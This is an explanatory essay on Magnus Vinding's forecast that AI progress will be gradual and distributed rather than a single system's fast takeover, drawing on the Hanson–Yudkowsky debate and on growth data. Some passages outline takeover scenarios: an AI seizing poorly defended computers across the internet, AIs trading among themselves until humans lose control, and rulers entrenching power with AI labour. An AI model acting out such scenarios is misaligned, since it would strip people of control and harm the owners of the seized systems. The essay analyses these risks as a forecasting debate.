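# Magnus Vinding on AI, power concentration and distributed technological progress

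## What does Vinding claim about the future of AI?

Magnus Vinding writes about ethics, mainly the reduction of suffering, and has also written since 2016 about how artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to develop. Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen, and his books include *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), *Reasoned Politics* (2022) and *Compassionate Purpose* (2026). He and Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a non-profit research organisation, in 2020, according to a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (Pablo and Leo, 2020).

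Vinding's central claim about AI is that if it comes to dominate the future, it will probably do so gradually, through a great many systems, tools and organisations that advance together. Vinding thinks this is considerably more likely than one system improving itself and outgrowing everybody else. The forecast does not depend on Vinding's ethical views, which are about what outcomes are most worth preventing.

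### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, especially intense suffering. In a general introduction from 2024, Knutsson and Vinding describe a range of these views. Strong negative utilitarians hold that minimising suffering is all that matters. Others accept that happiness has value but give severe suffering more weight, or combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights and other duties. Some apply the priority only to politics and public policy.

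Knutsson and Vinding themselves hold one of the more demanding views, that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating something good. They also find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, though they say their views do not depend on this. They reject the common charge that such views imply that the world should be destroyed, since a person can believe both that there are no positive goods and that destruction is wrong.

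An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. According to its *About us* page, the Center for Reducing Suffering gives these risks top priority because it holds that suffering matters equally whoever feels it and whenever it occurs, and that most sentient beings, in expectation, will live in the long-term future. The Center counts potentially sentient artificial beings among those who matter. AI is therefore relevant both as something that might hold power over the future and as something that might suffer in it.

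S-risks differ from extinction risks because humanity could die out without astronomical suffering, or survive and cause it while firmly in control. Vinding therefore does not treat human control of AI as a guarantee of a good outcome.

### The idea Vinding argues against

Most of Vinding's AI writing responds to the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines that design better machines make technology advance extremely fast. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding takes the reasoning for this idea from the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. In their account, people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. It improves itself, and because the improved version is an even better designer, the next improvement comes more easily. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) examines the closely related idea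 that self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not supported the growth assumptions it needs.

FOOM is a fast, local intelligence explosion, in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. The word "local" is important to Vinding because a whole economy of machines could in principle speed up together, which would be very different from one project pulling ahead while everyone else stays roughly where they were.

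In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), Vinding argued that people need to be clearer about what "intelligence" is before they can think clearly about the future of AI. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) replied to a discussion of Vinding's views between Baumann and Lukas Gloor. In December 2017, Vinding compiled *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*, which has additions up to November 2023. Vinding made the list because widely publicised books, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argued for the FOOM scenario, while apparently no full-length book argued against it. A 2020 essay argued against the analogy that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Two essays from 2022 stated Vinding's position in its most general form.

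A future is multipolar if several actors or AI systems hold significant power. Lock-in occurs when values or power structures become so entrenched that they persist for a very long time. One example would be a dictatorship, run by humans or machines, that no later generation could remove.

### What "dominated by AI" can mean

Vinding draws these distinctions most clearly in the essay *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, from September 2022. Vinding had noticed that some altruists moved rather quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that technical safety research aimed at fast takeoff scenarios is the best way to prevent bad outcomes. ("Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI capabilities rise far above the human level.) Vinding argues that this conclusion also depends on several assumptions about speed and concentration, none of which follow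 from the premise.

The premise that AI will dominate the future is vague, because "AI" could mean advanced machine learning software or brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. It could also mean humans who stay in power while they gradually upgrade their own brains with gene technologies and implants, until most of their intelligence would count as artificial by present standards. In that case, AI would dominate the future without anyone losing control to a machine.

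"Dominated by" is just as vague. Vinding points out that one can reasonably describe the government of a democratic country as mostly in power there. An AI with a similar share of power would then be mostly in power too. Even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power, if "absolute" means that only physics limits what the ruler can do. The phrase also doesn't distinguish how much power someone has from whether they exercise it in a democratic or a totalitarian way. An AI could, for example, hold most of the power inside an elected government.

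Evidence for one sense of dominance may therefore be no evidence for another. If someone showed that AI systems will eventually do most of the work of a state, this would at best support the claim that AI will be mostly in power. It would provide very little evidence about whether any system could ignore courts, rivals and voters.

Different kinds of AI might also exist side by side, with some regions making decisions roughly as democracies do now and others ruled autocratically. Vinding thinks this variety is especially likely if civilisation expands far into space, because distant regions would eventually lose all causal contact with each other.

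Taken alone, these conceptual points perhaps don't achieve much against people who worry about takeover. Those people can reply that they always meant machine learning systems with something close to total control, and that they have separate arguments for expecting such control. Vinding more or less grants this, and he ends the essay by admitting that its conceptual points probably don't contradict anyone's explicitly endorsed view. He is criticizing the habit of repeating one kind of AI story, along with its vocabulary, until other stories become hard to think of.

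In *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, Vinding also offers two explanations for why the FOOM scenario appeals to people. Humans evolved in egalitarian bands that had to watch for domineering individuals, so people may be quick to imagine an upstart who seizes control. Western cultures also tend to credit innovation to lone inventors, when it mostly comes from many small contributions. Both explanations are speculative, and why people believe something is weak evidence about whether it is true. Vinding says the biases are a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of FOOM and to re-examine it, but not to dismiss it.

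### Speed and concentration

Vinding claims that even if AI does become dominant in some strong sense, it might take many decades or even centuries to do so. He considers imminent or sudden change quite unlikely, mainly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth, but he gives no probability. He concedes that sudden change becomes more likely the more broadly one understands "a future dominated by AI".

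Vinding doubts that higher stakes justify focusing on the fast scenarios. Lock-in could also happen in a slowly growing world, where people might have a better chance of helping and a smaller risk of accidentally doing harm. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding's other 2022 essay, adds an argument about scale. If civilisation eventually spreads through space at close to the speed of light, getting there through annual growth of around 3 percent rather than at the fastest pace physics allows would delay the start by a few hundred years, or a few thousand at most. That delay is tiny over cosmic time, so the kind of civilisation that spreads matters far more than when it starts. This is a good reply to the claim that slow futures are smaller, but it leaves open whether people today can influence them. Vinding claims only that a focus on slow scenarios might be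 better.

Vinding also argues that even if AI development accelerates sharply, the growth could spread across an entire economy of machines rather than being concentrated. He sees whether growth would be concentrated or distributed as the main issue in the debate on FOOM between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published as a book. Vinding sides with Hanson and considers distributed growth considerably more likely, meaning progress that arises from many systems, firms, tools and people, with none far ahead of the rest.

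How fast AI progresses and how widely that progress is distributed are separate questions, as Hanson's position shows. Vinding reports that Hanson and the technology theorist Eric Drexler both think AI is quite likely to bring explosively fast growth, and that both expect this growth to come from a broad economy of AI systems. Vinding agrees with them about distribution but not about speed. Evidence of very rapid progress would therefore count against his forecast of gradual change, but not against his forecast of distributed change unless the progress was also happening mostly in one place.

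The essay on dominance discusses in much less detail the possibility that slow growth ends with power in few hands, and it mentions lock-in under slow growth only briefly. "Distributed growth" describes where progress comes from, while "multipolar" describes who holds power. Growth could therefore be distributed in a world that isn't multipolar, for example if thousands of firms contributed to a technology but one government controlled its use.

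Vinding denies that any of these forecasts settles what to work on. One argument for focusing on the concentrated scenarios, even if they are improbable, is that influence over the one winning system would matter so much. Vinding replies that one would have to pick the winner in advance and could easily pick wrongly. Work on values and institutions may also shape AI outcomes, so technical AI safety and AI governance are not the only options.

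### What Vinding does not claim

Vinding objects to treating these views as AI scepticism. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* compares a model in which human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to progress (Model 1) with one in which it is one bottleneck among many (Model 2). Vinding favours Model 2, but argues that the comparison isn't a clash between an "AI priority" camp and an "AI skepticism" camp. Neither model implies that people should be unconcerned about AI, and both are compatible with making the avoidance of AI catastrophe a top priority. The models lead to different conclusions about which bad outcomes are likely and how best to prevent them.

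Model 2 also sets no limit on what AI can do. Vinding allows that machines may surpass 80, 90 or even 100 percent of human cognitive abilities, but expects other bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth even then. An impressive new AI achievement would not refute that expectation unless it led to much faster growth.

Vinding makes similar disclaimers elsewhere. Vinding ends the essay on chimpanzees by saying that its points are "by no means a case for complacency about risks from AI". In *Effective altruism and common sense*, Vinding accepts that the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, is right to focus strongly on AI, but complains that people have done a great deal of clever analysis that assumes FOOM and comparatively little on whether FOOM is plausible. Nor does Vinding deny that differences in intelligence matter. Gloor and Baumann's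 conversation attributed something like that denial to Vinding, who replied in 2017 that such differences are clearly consequential in many contexts, but that cognitive ability is only part of what lets anyone achieve their goals.

In an excerpt from *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding argues that a system without consciousness could not outperform the best humans in practically every field, because being wise about ethics requires knowing what suffering is like, and a science of the mind needs someone who can report experiences. A critic might dispute both premises. Even if they hold, the conclusion offers little reassurance about power, since a system might run factories, write software or command an army without any insight into suffering. The conclusion also does not apply to conscious AI systems, which are a separate worry for a suffering-focused writer.

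The most recent essay on AI on Vinding's blog is *Thoughts on AI pause*, from 6 June 2024. In it, Vinding strongly agrees with advocates of a pause that preventing horrific AI-controlled outcomes is a matter of massive moral urgency, and considers it about equally urgent to prevent horrific human-controlled outcomes. A new release of *Reflections on Intelligence* followed on 29 September 2024. Vinding evidently updated the book's text, since *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt labelled "2016/2024", cites Vinding's work from 2021 and 2022 as grounds for doubting a growth explosion. Later blog posts up to 23 June 2026, including *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, deal with UFOs, free will, uncertainty about the far future, and virtue. Vinding does not revise the view of AI in any of them, so the forecast dates from before the AI progress of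 2025 and 2026.

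## Why would progress come from a whole economy, and could power still concentrate?

Vinding expects gradual, distributed progress because he thinks that thinking is only one of many limits on what humanity can achieve. People who believe a clever enough machine could soon do almost anything usually treat it as the main limit. The disagreement starts with what "intelligence" means.

### Two meanings of intelligence

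In his 2022 essay on two contrasting models, Vinding separates two definitions of intelligence. Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive ability, roughly what IQ tests try to measure. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Intelligence 1 is clearly part of Intelligence 2, but people disagree about how large a part.

To show the difference, Vinding imagines in another essay that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster and power plants would produce no more energy. Smarter people might improve this equipment sooner, but Vinding says most machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency a couple of times at most.

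In *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), Kaj Sotala, who reviewed Vinding's *Reflections on Intelligence*, describes Vinding's view that people achieve things by using many kinds of tools. These include mental tools (such as language processing), vocal cords and hands, physical devices, ideas learned from others, and the services of a specialised economy. Almost anyone can order a laptop or a pencil, though nobody could make either alone.

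Vinding thinks that people who argue for an intelligence explosion often switch from one definition of intelligence to the other. It is plausible that AI will keep getting better at cognitive tasks. If "intelligence" then comes to mean the ability to achieve goals in general, it seems to follow that AI will also get better at producing energy and building chip factories, but this needs separate evidence. The distinction doesn't rule out such evidence. A system with enough Intelligence 1 might get other people's tools by trading, persuading or stealing.

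### Models 1 and 2

Vinding's two models give different answers to three questions:

- How much of Intelligence 2 does Intelligence 1 make up? A very large part on Model 1, and a rather modest part on Model 2.
- How much does individual human cognitive ability limit growth? It is by far the main bottleneck on Model 1, and one significant bottleneck among many on Model 2.
- How suddenly will machines surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth? Perhaps within months or weeks on Model 1, and over many decades or even centuries on Model 2.

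Vinding presents the models as opposite ends of a spectrum and doesn't claim that either captures anyone's view exactly. The two models lead to different accounts of the same history.

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | There are thousands of times more people than in 20,000 BC, and somewhat more growth. Machines surpass people at no cognitive task. | Scientific instruments and tools for farming and mining already do much to determine which tools people can build next. |
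| 1950 | Machines begin to surpass people at a few narrow tasks, such as calculating the digits of pi. | People are one part of a network that includes engines, telephones and computers. Without engines or telecommunications, growth would stop. |
| 2020 | AI programs such as AlphaZero and GPT-3 surpass people in many domains or come close, but human ability is still the main limit on growth. | Machines do a large share of design, calculation, transport and manufacturing. Neither people nor machines do this work alone. |
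| 2040 | AI surpasses virtually all human cognitive abilities and improves itself. The economy doubles within months or weeks, or faster. | Software surpasses people in still more domains, and technology advances roughly along its existing trend. |

The year 2040 is only illustrative. Under Model 1, growth should explode once machines surpass a high enough share of human abilities, so that share is the number to watch. Under Model 2, the more useful measure is how much external tools contribute to progress. That contribution has been growing for thousands of years, and Vinding sees no particular point at which it should set off an explosion.

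One reader of the essay objected that a person could accept all three of Model 2's answers and still expect explosive growth. Vinding agreed that the model doesn't rule this out, but thinks it makes such growth much less likely, because removing any single bottleneck wouldn't start it.

### Tools that build better tools

Vinding argues that AI would not be the first technology that could improve itself, because the whole toolset, rather than any single machine, has been doing so for centuries. People have always used their most advanced tools, together with all the older ones, to make the next generation.

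Vinding takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers design new microprocessors on computers that run on earlier ones. Faster chips allow more sophisticated simulations and let design software take over more of the work from the many hundreds of people who work on each chip, which leads to still faster chips. Naam points out that this loop did not produce runaway growth. Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, as did Google's growth in revenue, employees and servers. Vinding adds that even these companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend entirely on the rest of it. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks.

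The Intel example shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an explosion. It is weaker evidence about a loop with no people in it, because Intel's engineers don't think any faster when the chips improve. So the share of AI research that AI can do matters a good deal.

Vinding also argues from cultural evolution that better tools and accumulated culture removed the most important bottlenecks to growth. Over the last 20,000 years, humanity went from almost no growth to a modern economy, yet human brains don't seem to have become significantly bigger or more advanced. Some groups before then may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. In a passage that Sotala quotes from *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding says that a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little". On this view, the human advantage comes from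 millions of people sharing and building up knowledge, mainly through language.

Yudkowsky interprets this history differently in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He agrees that science and technology advanced while the human brain stayed the same, but takes this to mean that nobody has yet seen what happens when an inventor can redesign itself. Vinding is right that unchanged brains can't explain why growth changed. But because brains didn't change, the last 20,000 years provide little evidence about what better brains would have achieved.

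### Could one system pull ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, with "fast" meaning "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

Yudkowsky's argument about speed compares two kinds of growth. If researchers of constant ability improve a technology at a steady rate *m*, total progress after time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. If the technology improves itself, the rate depends on how good it already is, so *dy/dt = my* and progress follows an exponential curve, *y = e^(mt)*. A self-improving AI would contain a whole chain of such loops. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) expects the chain either to peter out, because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or to "go FOOM", meaning that the AI improves explosively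 fast. He argues that an intermediate pace, which people could follow, would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

A reader pointed out that *m* can have any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast growth. This seems right, since with *m* at 3 percent a year the same formula describes an ordinary economy. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a slow takeoff unlikely while admitting that nobody can calculate the trajectory. He answered that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. But the size of the target depends on how strong the returns are, and he had no measurement of that.

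Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains in resources. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, the fifty years of work would shrink to five. The extra computers would also help with each later improvement.

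Yudkowsky made a separate argument for why the gains would stay in one system, which was that minds with different designs would find it hard to trade knowledge. Two AIs that see the same apple may represent it in incompatible ways, so an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to another. He also thought that one large mind would beat many small ones. In his view, a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to a single scientist who has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly.

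Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that keeps its inventions to itself and uses them to improve its own tools, until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team existed to build tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it failed because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

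He has kept to this view. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson compared intelligence to an economy divided into industries. He said Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy, and that an insight in one area of AI would similarly not give its developer the lead in every area. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the probability of a takeover by a lone AI at much less than one percent. Such a takeover would require a technical advance that is very large, improves abilities broadly and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considers each of these conditions rare and the combination even rarer.

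AI has since developed in ways that count against parts of both positions. Language models from different companies all read and write ordinary text and code, so they can use each other's work much more easily than Yudkowsky expected. But a single model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and translate, which fits badly with Hanson's picture of intelligence as a set of separate industries. Hanson also expected AI to start with uploaded human brains, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges his position less relevant today because machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading. Vinding's argument doesn't have this weakness because it depends on how tools build tools, not on which kind of AI comes first.

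Vinding disagrees with Hanson about how fast the economy will grow. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects that some time in the next few centuries, after a transition of about a decade, the world economy may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years. Vinding puts the probability that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year at less than 20 percent.

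### Why a lone takeover may seem too likely

Vinding (2021), in *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, describes two biases that he thinks favour FOOM, one about upstarts and one about lone inventors. He takes the idea about upstarts from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that early human groups acted together to keep domineering individuals down. The idea about inventors comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution and finds that people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that many advances are lucky combinations of existing ideas, and that how well people are connected usually matters more than any individual.

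Henrich's point is stronger than the one about upstarts, because it is also direct evidence about how innovation works. The point about upstarts could even count in the other direction. If humans evolved to watch for domineering individuals, it was presumably because such individuals sometimes took over. This doesn't support FOOM, but it is a reason to watch what powerful people might do with AI.

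### A takeover by many systems

Sotala found Vinding's case against a lone takeover the most eloquent he had read, but thought one important part of it was getting weaker. In *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding argues that much of what runs the economy is knowledge nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig or how to read faces. A machine could acquire this tacit knowledge only through long trial and error, so it would have to work with the people who already have it.

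Sotala replied that tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was quickly becoming good at. Computers were already better than people at recognising faces. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 percent, although engineers had already optimised them heavily. AI also doesn't have to learn how people do a job if a company can redesign the job around the AI. Amazon, for instance, arranges goods in its warehouses in an order that makes little sense to people, and software directs workers to them. Businesses that profit from AI will install more sensors and collect more data. By the time general AI arrives, much of the old know-how may be obsolete.

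Sotala then describes a collective version of FOOM, which he takes partly from the writer J. Storrs Hall. Many AIs trade with people at first because this is useful. But to an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, the wait after hiring another AI could feel like an hour, and the wait after hiring a human like a month and a half. Eventually the AIs might trade almost entirely with each other. Hall imagined an AI community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade. In this scenario, progress comes from a whole community of systems, as Vinding expects, but people still lose control.

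Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Hanson. According to the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trade even with partners who are better at everything. Yudkowsky replied that an employer also has to train workers, supervise them and check their work. If AIs think fast enough, these costs could exceed the value of anything a human produces. People also couldn't install the improvements that AIs sell to one another, so they would be like a country that nobody can invest in.

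The main weakness of the collective scenario is physical work. Sotala acknowledges that an AI's speed advantage applies only to mental tasks, and that the AI might as well order manufactured goods from people. A reader of the review added that slow manufacturing and transport should rule out a takeover within minutes or days, and might make one take several decades. Vinding's bottlenecks therefore give people more time but don't guarantee that they will keep their influence.

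### From distributed progress to distributed power

Recent competition between AI companies counts against a single winner. In October and November 2026, several companies traded the lead in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings within weeks. If a small lead in AI quickly became unbeatable, first place shouldn't have kept changing hands. But the rankings are only partial evidence, because companies also have unreleased models.

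A few companies are not a whole economy, though. They depend on data centres that very few organisations can afford, and a government that wanted to control advanced AI might only need to control a few sites. In his 2008 contributions to the debate, Hanson says the gap between a winner and its competitors shrinks when competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products, and grows when resources are unequal and past success makes future success easier. AI companies do copy each other's methods, but a successful model also brings in money for the next data centre, so these factors don't clearly favour either outcome.

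Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), describes a typical local takeover scenario that starts with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. A company that already owns a large share of the world's AI hardware would need a much smaller jump to take over. The present competition may also be weak evidence about other kinds of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a future type of AI, very different from today's language models, that might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. One group could then pull ahead even without recursive self-improvement. The estimate is speculative, and its author calls it unusual, but evidence about language models can't refute it.

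Political power could also become concentrated while many companies and AI systems still compete. Rulers have always needed many people to work, pay taxes, run the administration and fight, and those people can resist by striking, delaying orders or refusing to shoot. A ruler who could replace most of them with AI would have much less reason to fear their refusal, or to keep them educated and prosperous. The ruler wouldn't need to own the best AI or stop others from building it. Several companies could supply the systems, and competition between them would lower the price.

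This might not happen quickly or everywhere. Replacing soldiers and factory workers takes robots, energy and factories as well as software, and on Model 2 all of these are bottlenecks. Suppliers might refuse to sell, and courts, voters or rival states might intervene while they still have enough power. But a ruler might not need to replace everyone. Automating surveillance and the most important parts of the police and administration could make organised resistance very difficult.

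*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that could arise if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. It also recommends acting in advance to prevent extreme concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse. Fast progress would leave institutions less time to respond, but the argument about labour doesn't depend on fast progress, because a population could lose its bargaining power over fifty years of ordinary growth.

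In the essay on the two models, Vinding refers to "scenarios with more distributed growth and power", as though distributed growth and distributed power went together, and suggests that better institutions might be the best way to influence such a future. But Vinding doesn't assume that people will use power well. In the essay on an AI pause, Vinding says it is unclear whether human control would carry a smaller risk of astronomical suffering than losing control to AI. Vinding mentions that Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, puts the probability at only 52 percent that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AI. Vinding's reasons for pessimism include human moral failings and competitive pressures that would probably exist whoever was in charge.

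Vinding ends the essay on the two models by calling for more research on which kinds of lock-in would be most worrying in a world of distributed growth, how they might come about and how people could prevent them. The replacement of human labour is one way lock-in might come about, but he doesn't develop that idea there.

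## Do growth trends and recent AI progress support Vinding?

Vinding expects gradual change mainly because economic growth has been slowing for about sixty years, even as computers have taken over more and more work. Most of the figures are in the essay on the two models, and *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding, 2021) lists similar evidence.

### Sixty years of slower growth

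The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, but its average growth fell from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. Vinding calls this unprecedented, because at every earlier point in history three doublings had been enough for growth to speed up. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution followed.

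Estimates of ancient output are very rough, but this probably doesn't matter much, because the early doublings took so long that growth had clearly sped up by the end of them. A bigger problem is that the slowdown may have a cause that AI would remove. Population growth has fallen since the 1960s, which means fewer new workers and inventors. Vinding accepts that this explains part of the slowdown but not all, because US productivity growth has also slowly fallen for decades while the number of researchers rose steeply.

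Progress in computer hardware has slowed as well. Growth in the performance of the world's top 500 supercomputers began to fall between about 2010 and 2015. When Vinding wrote, the fastest machine had about a tenth of the performance predicted by the 1993 to 2013 trend. Vinding also cites projections that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would reach its limit around 2025. World energy use has risen roughly in step with economic output, so an economic explosion would probably need an explosion in energy production, but growth in energy production has also been falling.

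Many machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps and power transmission often run at around 90 percent efficiency. Solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late 1800s, but could at most roughly double that again. One reader of the essay called these examples cherry-picked, since today's heat pumps are far below their theoretical maximum and machines that break up rock are only about 1 percent efficient. Vinding replied that the examples weren't meant to represent all technologies.

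Vinding considers each of these observations weak evidence but finds them fairly compelling together. They overlap a good deal, as Vinding acknowledges. If useful ideas have become harder to find, then the slowdowns in economic growth, productivity growth and hardware progress are partly measurements of the same thing.

The slowdown is relevant to AI because computers were replacing human thinking throughout it. If Model 1 were right, growth should arguably have sped up as machines surpassed people at calculation and memory. One reply is that only certain skills matter, such as strategic planning or writing code, and that growth will explode once machines have them. Vinding takes this possibility seriously, but asks why coding would cause explosive growth when superhuman arithmetic did not. Vinding also doubts that coding skill would help much with making chips, which depends on equipment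 quality as well as knowledge.

### How fast is explosive?

People use "explosive growth" for very different rates. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the researcher Tom Davidson uses it for anything above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years. The explosion in Model 1 is far more extreme. An economy that doubles every two months ends the year 64 times as large, which is growth of 6,300 percent.

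| Growth per year | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | World economy in the 2010s |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |
| 100 percent | 1 year | The threshold in Vinding's probability estimate |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months | Vinding's example of a much more extreme explosion |

Vinding's figure is less than 20 percent, while Davidson gives a more than 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. Davidson also gives at least a 25 percent chance, and perhaps 40 percent, to a slowdown in which the economy takes about fifty years to double. A person could hold both Vinding's view and Davidson's, since growth of 50 percent a year would be explosive by Davidson's definition but below Vinding's threshold. Vinding's estimate has no end date, so a few more years of ordinary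 growth would do little to confirm it.

### How much can a bottleneck hold back?

Suppose a company needs ten hours to make a product, five for design and five for assembly. If AI makes the design instantaneous, the product still takes five hours, so the process is only twice as fast, and better design software can't speed it up further.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a formal version of this argument, in which tasks that are hard to automate hold back the growth of the whole economy. In a simple case of such a model, output is *Y = 2xy/(x + y)*, where *x* is the amount of automated work and *y* the amount of work that AI can't do. If both start at 1, output is 1. As *x* grows without limit, output approaches 2 but can't exceed it unless *y* grows too. They also present models in which automation makes growth accelerate forever, or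 makes output infinite within a finite time, but they don't claim that these are realistic. Vinding's impression is that they are tentatively sceptical of an explosion.

A bottleneck of this kind limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly it rises. If the doubling in the example took fifty years, it would add only about 1.4 percent a year to growth. But if AI could speed up 95 percent of a process without limit, the whole process would become 20 times as fast. If this happened over ten years, growth would average about 35 percent a year, above Davidson's threshold. So one can accept that bottlenecks exist and still expect a decade of explosive growth. Vinding's argument also requires that the remaining bottlenecks are large or that automation is slow, as Model 2 assumes.

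### AI as a population of workers

The reader who objected that Model 2 is compatible with explosive growth was Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forum page *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* includes his side of a long exchange with Vinding.

Shah thinks growth accelerated for most of history because of a feedback loop. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. The loop broke when higher incomes no longer led people to have more children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn money into AI workers far more easily than into people. A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train and then works about eight hours a day, while a factory might produce a skilled robot in days.

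Vinding calls this by far the most plausible account of how growth could explode, but argues that it would require an explosion in hardware, whose growth has been slowing. Shah replied that he was thinking mainly of more hardware, from many more mines and chip factories, together with more efficient software, so individual chips wouldn't have to improve much. Vinding answered that building more hardware becomes expensive when efficiency stops rising, and that the money available for investment would also grow more slowly.

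Vinding also pointed out that the number of robots in use was growing by roughly 12 percent a year. He argued that if robots became the main workforce and each one contributed no more to growth than before, total growth would still not exceed 12 percent. Shah thought this figure was irrelevant, since most of today's robots are a different technology from general-purpose ones. He compared it to using the current rate of building fusion plants to predict the rate once fusion is cheap. He argued that if a new technology improves by 20 percent a year and overtakes an old one that improves by 5 percent, people will start buying the new one much faster.

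Vinding replied that this overtaking has been going on for decades, one task at a time. Machines already lift heavy objects, do long calculations and make chips, and growth fell by almost half while they took over this work. If each new machine replaces people at only a few more tasks, demand for machines need not jump suddenly at any point.

Shah agreed that falling growth rates are significant evidence for Vinding, and that building more hardware would not cause an explosion without new ideas. Vinding agreed that AI and robots would at some point match people at the tasks people now do best. They didn't settle whether this will happen gradually. History supports Vinding's view that it will, but past machines were narrow. Shah is describing general-purpose systems, and one of those could overtake people at thousands of tasks within a few years.

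Even then, robots might take a while to catch up. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that companies can copy software almost instantly but must build each robot from physical components in factories. A sudden jump in what robots can do would come before the jump in their numbers. This somewhat supports Vinding on physical work, though a delay of several years would still be short for a forecast that covers decades or centuries.

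### Could AI research speed itself up?

Shah's loop also depends on AI producing new ideas, and Thorstad doubts that ideas would come fast enough. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research.

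Thorstad also warns against extending a fast trend indefinitely. In 1960, a model of population growth projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad finds similar curves in arguments for an intelligence explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such growth needs very strong evidence, though he doesn't say the growth is physically impossible.

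His burden-of-proof argument is good, but the research data don't show that a loop would fizzle out. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far doubles the quality of AI software *r* times, and that software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of quality then takes less time than the last if *r* is greater than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, because each doubling requires more research than the one before.

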